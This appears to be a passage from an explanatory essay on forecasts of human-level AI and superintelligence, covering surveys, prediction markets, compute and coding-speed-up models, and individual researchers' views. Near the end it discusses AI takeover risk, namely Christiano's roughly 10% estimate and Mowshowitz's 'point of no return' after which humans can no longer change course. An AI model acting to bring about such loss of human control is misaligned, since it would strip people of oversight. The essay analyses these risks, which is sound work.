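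The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of all jobs, 69 years after their date for all tasks. In 2022 the date for jobs had been 2164. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the time it takes to put AI to work across the economy. But slow adoption alone can hardly explain a delay of 69 years, because jobs consist of tasks, and businesses would have a strong incentive to use machines that were better and cheaper at every one of them. Respondents may be more doubtful when they picture a whole job, such as a surgeon's or a judge's, than when they read the word "task".

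Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions of AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever one asks. The surveys fit this only some of the time:

| Asked in | Standard | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
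| 2022 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Most of LEAP agrees that AGI exists, if it ever does | 2050 | 24 |

The three AI Impacts surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, are the most comparable. Between the first and the last, the expected wait fell by 21 years. Only seven years had passed, so the expected date moved 14 years earlier. Most of the fall in the wait came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

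### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus forecasters can change their probabilities at any time, so the forecasts reflect news sooner than a yearly survey does. The site's two main questions about human-level AI each require a single system to pass several tests, which rules out a collection of specialised programs.

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) posed the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The tests include answering the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from pictures of the questions, and exploring all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (The Decoder, 2023) reported that the system must also be able to explain what it does. It gave the median forecast as January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020.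 By late October 2025 the median was October 2027. A year later, with January 2026 past, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027, with quartiles of September 2026 and November 2029.

The harder question, by Barnett (2020), has a median of April 2030. It includes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the AI and people can send pictures and sound as well as text, according to a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold (*When will the first general AI system be devised*). It also has a robotics requirement, so a system that could do nearly all mental work might still fail.

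| Date of forecast | Median for the harder question | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 and June 2045 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| Late October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | – |

The entry for February 2025 comes from an older copy of the Metaculus page, and the one for February 2026 from a copy at Longterm Wiki. Between February 2025 and December 2026, the median moved more than three years later and then returned to April 2030, where it had started. That date was just over five years away in February 2025 but less than three and a half years away in December 2026, so the forecast wait had shortened. The gap between the quartiles also narrowed, from more than eleven years in February 2025 to about eight and a half in late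 October 2026.

In April 2026, Manifold's copy of this question had an expected year of 2036, three years later than the Metaculus median that February. The two groups may not disagree, because Manifold reports an average rather than a median. Someone who gives a 90% chance to 2031 and a 10% chance to 2081 has a median of 2031 but an average of 2036. Manifold's market had only 23 traders, compared with about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus.

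Even questions about capability involve some delay before recognition. The titles of both Metaculus questions require somebody to devise the system, test it and announce the result publicly. A system that could pass would not settle either question if a company kept it private. Nor would a public system that nobody had put through all the tests, and companies have little reason to test their systems on an old video game. A question could therefore resolve months or years after AI first had the abilities.

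Passing the tests might not produce agreement, either. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the estimate is weak evidence, but the market shows how someone can accept that a system passed the test and still not consider it AGI. If the creator is typical, people will still argue about whether AGI has arrived after the tests are passed, which the median forecast puts in April 2030.

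### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once human-level AI existed. This is a direct question about whether superintelligence will arrive suddenly.

| Group | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |
| People from AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
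| People from the philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited researchers | 5% | 50% |

In all four groups, the median respondent thought a takeoff of under two years was possible but unlikely. If the probability between two and 30 years is spread evenly, the overall answers imply a median takeoff of about 19 years. For the most-cited researchers, the median would be 30 years, which Bostrom defines as a slow takeoff. This is good evidence that experts in 2012 and 2013 expected a long period between human-level AI and superintelligence, during which people could notice what was happening.

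Forecasters on Metaculus now expect a much shorter gap. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the Metaculus user casens (2021) asked for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast was about 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in late October 2026. At the later date, forecasters gave a 25% chance to a gap shorter than 8.5 months and a 25% chance to one longer than 117 months, or almost ten years.

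The period measured in this question also starts early, because weak AGI only has to pass the easier set of tests and might still be below human level at most jobs. If it reaches human level some time later, the gap between that point and superintelligence is shorter than 28 months. The contrast with the survey of 2012 and 2013 is therefore even bigger than the difference in the figures, although different people answered.

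Adding the median gap of 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, oddly before the median date for the harder question about human-level AI. One reason is that adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and only 357 people had forecast the gap, compared with 1,800 for weak AGI. Another is that the harder question includes a robotics requirement, and an AI could surpass everyone at mental work before anyone built it a capable body. Forecasters may also not have compared their answers, and the site doesn't require consistency.

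Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* has the same problem. It defines "fast" as a superintelligence transforming society within six months of the first AGI. In early 2026 traders gave a 20% chance that this would happen before 2030 and an 84% chance that it would happen after 2030 or never, which adds up to 104%. The market had 20 traders and used play money, so nobody had enough reason to correct the prices.

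Another market on Manifold depends on two polls of the site's users. One is a monthly poll on whether weak AGI exists, and the other, a similar poll planned to start in September 2024, is on whether superintelligence does. Neither poll defines its term. Traders bet on whether a majority will say "yes" to superintelligence within about six months of the first majority for weak AGI. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed.

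The time between AI reaching human level and reaching superintelligence can be very different from the time between people recognizing each one. For example, AI might reach human level in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030, but most people might accept the first only in late 2030, because of what the superintelligence had just done. The takeoff would have lasted three years, but polls would suggest it took a few months, so a gradual arrival would look sudden.

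### How far to trust the dates

People who choose to take part in a forecast may not be typical of those who know about the subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the 421 participants in a forecasting exercise expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Most had heard about the exercise through a newsletter on AI or its publisher's posts on X. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for the same standard. New evidence may explain some of the 17-year difference, but people who subscribe to such a newsletter are probably more likely than most to expect AI that capable soon.

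The wording of a question can matter even more. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour entirely, or would change the world as profoundly. The median was 13% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. In the tournament itself, their median forecasts that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 were higher, at 20.5% and 45.5%. The stricter definition in the 2070 question is the most likely explanation, though not everybody answered both questions and the 2070 question offered no reward for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that changing only the framing of a question, and not the definition, can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

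LEAP has also had wording problems. For an early survey, its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and that the institute had reported the percentages as probabilities. A forecaster can be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute corrected its description. The AGI question of 2026 doesn't have the second problem, because members gave a probability that a majority would agree.

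Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have proved their skill, but on questions that resolved much sooner than 2050 or 2065, and nobody can have a record of forecasting an event that happens once. AI experts and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress in the short run, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

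Surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues think this strengthens the evidence, but their argument relies on the forecasts being independent, and forecasters read each other's work. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited Metaculus medians, the AI Impacts survey and Cotra's shortened timelines among their reasons for expecting AI sooner, and one team thought it might be wise to defer to such forecasts. If one influential forecast is wrong, others may therefore repeat the mistake.

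## What quantitative models say about the date

Unlike a survey median, a quantitative model shows how its forecast was reached, because building one requires specifying what is growing, how fast it grows and how far it has to go. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one of the simplest, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies. At the end of 2025 that revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

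The date depends on guesses about how fast revenue will grow and how much revenue would show that AI had reached human level. If revenue grows only threefold a year, the date moves to autumn 2033. If $10 trillion a year would be enough, it moves to spring 2030. Academic economists' forecasts also depend on such guesses. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula to forecast AI's effect on productivity, but they reach very different conclusions because their inputs differ.

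### Estimates based on the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI with the human brain's abilities. The lowest estimate was based on the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest on all the computation in the evolution of animals. Cotra then forecast when somebody could afford that much computing power, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Her median was 2050 for "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

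Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, she wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She did not present this as her own median.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model also based its threshold for AGI on the brain, but it accounted for AI's contribution to AI research. With his original settings, it projected AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the same model with newer data projects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project.

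### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the group behind *AI 2027*, extrapolates from tests of AI instead of from the brain. It models a leading AI company's effective compute, which is the company's computing power for training multiplied by the efficiency of its software. More effective compute produces better AI, which speeds up the research that makes the software more efficient.

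The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). An AC could do all the company's programming on its own, as productively as the human programmers would without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The model dates this milestone by extrapolating a measure of AI's coding ability. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, which delays the date, and for AI's growing help with research, which brings it forward.

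In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the company's best human researcher in taste and can also do all the coding. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding becomes automatic, but long if taste improves slowly and the company has too few chips for experiments, because extra programmers then mostly wait for results.

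After that, AI does all the research. The next major milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), requires an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation. A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

As in the growth model, the length of this last stage depends on how quickly researchers improve compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the median settings from December 2025, improvements in taste alone would not cause an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling took less time than the last. A growing supply of chips can also help the company reach superintelligence. The fastest simulated takeoffs take a few months, and the slowest stall until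 the company gets much more computing power.

The authors don't know the correct inputs, so they run many simulations with values drawn from ranges they consider plausible. Each author then adjusts the resulting median. In December 2025, Eli Lifland added more than a year to his median for the AC, mainly to account for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

### How long a task must an Automated Coder handle?

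The original version used METR's time horizon to predict when the AC would arrive, so each author had to guess the horizon at which a company could do without human programmers. At an 80% success rate, Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess was three years and Lifland's was 125 years. These guesses are 5.4 doublings apart, which alone would separate their dates by about two and a half years if the horizon doubled every five and a half months, as both then estimated.

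They also expected each doubling to take less time than the last, even without AI's help in research. They reasoned that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and growth with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity.

One author explained this with a simple picture in a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog. The numbers here are invented. A person starts a project from nothing and adds 10 points of quality an hour. An AI produces 20 points at once but adds only 5 an hour afterwards, so the person catches up after four hours and the AI's time horizon is four hours. If the AI improves to 8 points an hour, the horizon becomes 10 hours. At 9.5 points an hour it is 40 hours, and at 10 the person never catches up.

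A physicist in the same discussion objected that no finite machine can have an infinite time horizon, because AI's performance tends to level off as it spends longer on a problem, as a person's would. He also thought an infinite horizon was unnecessary, since an AI that reliably handled ten-year tasks would already match all the programming in a typical engineer's career. Kokotajlo answered that the time horizon should mean the task length above which an employer would be better off hiring a person. By that definition, the horizon is infinite if AI beats people at tasks of every length.

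The date depends heavily on which side of this dispute is right. With a steady exponential and his other inputs unchanged, Kokotajlo's version put the AC in 2034, five years later than if doubling times shrink. But METR had measured a faster doubling time since 2024, about four months, and with that rate even a steady exponential gave 2030.

### How much does AI speed up programmers?

By August 2026 the authors preferred a measure with a clearer finishing line. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used the coding speed-up, *u*. If *u* is 3, programmers with AI get through their work three times as fast as they would without it. The part that AI adds is *u* − 1, and the authors assume that this part doubles at a steady rate. If *D* is the doubling time and *U* is the speed-up at which an AC exists, the wait is

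*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Suppose that *u* is 3 at the start of January 2027, the doubling time is six months and the finishing line is 17. AI's part has to grow from 2 to 16, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. The AC arrives in July 2028. Other values of *D* and *U* give these dates:

| Doubling time | Finishing line 17 | Finishing line 33 | Finishing line 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
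| 3 months | October 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| 6 months | July 2028 | January 2029 | July 2029 |
| 9 months | April 2029 | January 2030 | October 2030 |

Raising the finishing line almost fourfold adds only two doublings, while tripling the doubling time triples the wait. The small effect of moving the finishing line is this method's main advantage over time horizons, for which the authors' finishing lines differed forty-fold.

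The present speed-up is hard to measure, however. A METR experiment found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a finishing line of 20, which give May 2028. With his other two values unchanged, a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027 and a speed-up of 1.1 gives October 2029.

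The doubling time comes from the same kind of evidence. Anthropic's surveys showed the speed-up rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's part, the amount above 1, therefore grew twelve-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to three and a half months because one of the models, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The growth rate is roughly right if staff always exaggerate the speed-up by the same proportion, but too high if they have become more enthusiastic.

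The authors added a third method based on revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates for the AC. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging, but he had chosen the inputs for all his own versions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

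### One year of changing dates

| Update | Kokotajlo's median for the AC | Lifland's median for the AC | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less help from early AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and revenue added |

The December dates were later than those from the model behind *AI 2027*, but new evidence caused little of the change. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model put full automation of coding in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a programming mistake had exaggerated the speed-up. Slower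 growth in chips and staff, limited computing power for experiments, and revised inputs each added about a year.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again after METR revised its tests and measured several new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon required for the AC from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that cut alone makes the AC arrive about six months earlier. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

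In August the third author, Brendan Halstead, published his first forecast, with a median of January 2029. The three disagreed much more about how late an AC might arrive than about how early. Each gave at least a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027, but the date by which they were 90% confident of one ranged from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland. They clarified that their forecasts assumed AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

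### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gave much earlier dates, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If progress there is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR guessed, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A reconstruction of *AI 2027* does not reach 1.7 until about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. Real progress was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

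This reversed much of the previous December's revision. The group had moved its dates later mainly because it expected AI to help little before coding was fully automated, but METR's report suggested that AI was already helping a great deal.

The group now concentrated on the SAR and dated it in several ways:

| What the authors extrapolated | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
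| AI's research taste, improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The research speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

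Every author concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had expected the SAR soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The February date comes from keeping only the simulations that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Of 10,000 simulations run with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 would remain. In the remaining simulations, AI was already good at research, and in the median one it had as much research taste as a median researcher by September 2026. When a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 was also required, the SAR arrived later, because the simulations that matched both figures had been accelerating less sharply.

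### How far to trust the November dates

The figure of 1.7 depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that guess, and METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations. If overall progress were only 1.3 times the old rate, the low end of what METR thought plausible, the same 80% share would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, close to the figure used for May.

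Filtering assumes the 1.7 is correct. Suppose instead that a forecaster starts with a 4% chance of such a large speed-up, and thinks a report like METR's is five times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The chance then rises to 17%. If the report is 50 times as likely, the chance rises to 68%. Someone who could read the redacted evidence might reasonably use the factor of 50, but an outsider has less reason to.

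Lifland and colleagues have a partial answer. Their conclusion doesn't depend on AI being the cause, because if AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate for any reason, a SAR will probably still arrive by the end of 2027. But this extrapolation also assumes the recent trend will continue. The surveys and the automation figures come from Anthropic too, so the rows of the table are much less independent than they look.

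Another objection is that tests exaggerate AI's ability to do research. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's time horizon seems to be about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards Epoch applies to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

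At METR's latest doubling time, a constant threefold gap would delay the dates by less than six months. Redwood Research finds no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. The delay would be much longer if the gap were as wide, and growing as fast, as Ramez Naam calculated from OpenAI's internal figures. The move from time horizons to coding speed-up also partly answers the objection, because the speed-up concerns real work.

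Research taste is harder to defend in this way. Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. A researcher's most valuable judgements may be about questions whose answers nobody can check for years, and there is little evidence that AI is close to the best people at those.

The SAR date depends much less on the strength of the feedback than the February date and the forecast for TED-AI do. Five of the six methods in the table leave out some or all of the further acceleration from automation, and they still give dates from 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates a lot. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed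 by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He disagrees modestly with the group, and the difference is probably a fair adjustment for how much the group relies on one company.

### Models of the whole economy

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), describes a broader loop in which investors pay for computing power, the computing power produces AI that can do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. According to AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034, about seven years later than the November forecasts. That is weak evidence for a later date, because GATE takes the computing power that AGI needs from estimates based on the brain, as Cotra did in 2020. Epoch AI says in its documentation that the results are not its own forecasts, and that the model's numbers are less reliable than its general patterns.

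GATE's economic results are much less conservative than its date for AGI. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that in the default run the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% now. The default leaves out investors' uncertainty and the difficulty of moving workers between tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a slower version that includes both, along with benefits from AI research that investors can't capture. Even in that version, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

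In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening but expect it to affect growth only after long and variable delays. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Moll and Imas note that growth reaches double digits only in that scenario.

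A company could therefore have a SAR in 2027 while the economy grows at a historically unremarkable rate. At 4.5% a year, output takes about 16 years to double. Paul Christiano's test is whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so it would give no result until long after the SAR arrived.

### A continuous rise compressed into months

None of these models depends on a sudden invention. In the AI Futures Model, AI's share of the research grows continuously, and the milestones are chosen points on a curve. Mowshowitz similarly says that recursive self-improvement will not begin at "8:52am on a Tuesday", even if there is a period when it has clearly started.

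The curve can still be very steep. If a SAR arrives in mid-2027 and TED-AI by the end of the year, AI goes from matching the best AI researchers to beating top experts at nearly everything in about six months. The NBER took longer than that to announce the start of three of the last four American recessions. A takeoff that short is far from certain, even on the group's own assumptions. In December 2025 Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following the AC within a year and a 60% chance within three years. In August the group began to allow for the time needed to train each new model, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead went further and assumed a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch the period from the AC to TED-AI to at least six months.

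The public might also not see the early milestones. The AC and the SAR are defined by what one company would choose if it had to give up either its human staff or its AI. The company will probably never have to choose, and its managers could disagree about the answer for months while the AI continued to improve.

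## How individual researchers and company leaders differ

METR's report on Anthropic persuaded the AI Futures Project to expect a SAR in 2027, but other people who follow AI closely drew different conclusions from it. They disagree about when AI will reach or pass human level and whether it will do so gradually. Someone's view on one question is a poor guide to their view on the other.

Some of the best-known forecasts come from company leaders. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, largely stood by his forecast that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. On the same panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that AI would have all human mental abilities by the end of the decade. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in December 2025 that there was a 50% chance of "minimal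 AGI", able to do the mental tasks people typically can, by 2028, a date he had been giving for more than fifteen years.

| Name | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast | View on gradualness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Very rapid change if AI automates AI research |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Many years of progress in one |
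| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 | Fast, but with no single starting moment |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI at Nobel level in many fields | 2026 or 2027, or soon after | |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human mental abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | |
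| Shane Legg | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 | A series of levels |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About ten years away | Blends into existing economic growth |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2025 | AGI | 5 to 20 years away | |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years away | |
| Yann LeCun | October 2026 (forecast from March 2024) | Human-level AI | At least a decade away | Gradual, field by field |
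| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | Eight of his ten requirements | Has bet against it by the end of 2027 | |
| Melanie Mitchell | 2024 | AGI, whose usual meaning she says has changed | | |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | November 2026 | Transformation of society | | Capability rises quickly, society changes more slowly |

The older rows may no longer describe what people think. Bengio gave his range before three years of rapid progress, and Patel's own forecasts have changed a lot. In 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. He writes in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected it by 2030.

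### Christiano and the end of the long warning

Christiano was for many years the leading defender of gradual takeoff, and in 2018 he proposed the test based on how fast world output doubles. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 interview on Patel's podcast, he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI taking over from humanity during that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

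Christiano's forecasts used to be much more cautious. Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano* (2023), gives his estimates as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Spread evenly over seven years, 15% is a little over 2% a year. His newer forecast of one in three for a single year is more than fifteen times as high, though the two milestones may not be identical.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member changed his mind because of METR's finding about Anthropic and a month in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results. In his second lecture, he called the surge in mathematics "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation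 board member says*, reports that he accepted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. But companies also put far more money and attention into machine learning, because automating AI research is one of their main goals.

Christiano also told Patel that there was "very little chance" of the transition looking smooth. This only partly reverses his old position, because he was talking about how rough the transition would be for the world rather than whether AI's abilities would jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the sentence before the remark, in which Christiano says developers will probably need to slow the process down. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

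Part of Christiano's old view still holds, because METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is the kind of modest early speed-up he expected. But his new forecast is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the world would change a great deal before the most powerful AI existed. If superintelligence arrived by November 2027, the economy would have been growing at about 3% a year until then, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted when the two argued in 2021. Even if capability had risen through many steps, most people would have had almost no warning from their daily lives.

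Christiano thinks superintelligence will more likely than not take longer than a year even if developers go at full speed, and he hopes they won't. He wants them to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, because a developer that slowed down for safety might otherwise lose its models to a rival that didn't. He thinks better security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. His 1 in 3 forecast therefore assumes a pace that he is trying to persuade the industry to abandon.

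### LeCun and the two exceptions

LeCun draws the opposite conclusion from gradual progress. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also expects a long wait because current AI depends on what it has learned from existing information and doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He thinks robots will need an entirely new kind of system that predicts what comes next, as people do, to handle actions they weren't trained to perform.

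In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun did not change his mind. He replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence, according to *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026). Since driverless cars exist, he probably meant that no single system can both prove theorems and drive. By that standard he is right, because one proof cannot show that an AI is superhuman at nearly everything.

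But LeCun conceded in Seoul that mathematics and software development are exceptions to his claim that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already built up. Those are the fields closest to AI research. If progress in them is enough to automate that research, AI could help find the new kind of system LeCun thinks is missing, and superhuman AI might arrive sooner than he expects. His longer schedule could still hold, however much AI improves at mathematics, if the missing ideas can come only from long experience with the physical world. His argument that AI improves field by field therefore rules out a rapid takeoff only if AI research is one of the fields that improve slowly.

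### Mowshowitz and the point of no return

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but he finds it useful to say when it has clearly begun. By then, people are less and less involved, and each advance brings the next one sooner. He also expects this to continue until it has produced at least as much progress as would once have taken many years.

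Mowshowitz treats losing control of AI in the same way. He expects people's ability to change course to fade gradually, yet he speaks of a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. An invented example shows why the phrase can be useful even though the boundary is blurred. Suppose that a government's chance of being able to stop a dangerous development is 90% today and falls by five percentage points a month, so that it is 30% after twelve months and 10% after sixteen. Nobody could name the month in which the government lost control, but everyone could know in advance that a law that takes a year and a half to pass would come too late.

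Mowshowitz lists the point of no return separately from a visible takeover, in which AIs are clearly in charge. The point of no return could come well before a visible takeover, so people might recognize it only in hindsight, when they tried to change something and failed. He considers it a realistic possibility for 2027, although unlikely. He is equally critical of plans that would fail if superintelligence arrived that year and plans that would fail if it didn't.

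Christiano and Mowshowitz both expect AI to advance quickly, though neither insists that it will do so in a single leap. LeCun expects it to advance slowly because he doesn't expect a single leap. All three could accept that progress will be smooth, but they disagree about how fast it will be.

### People are forecasting different things

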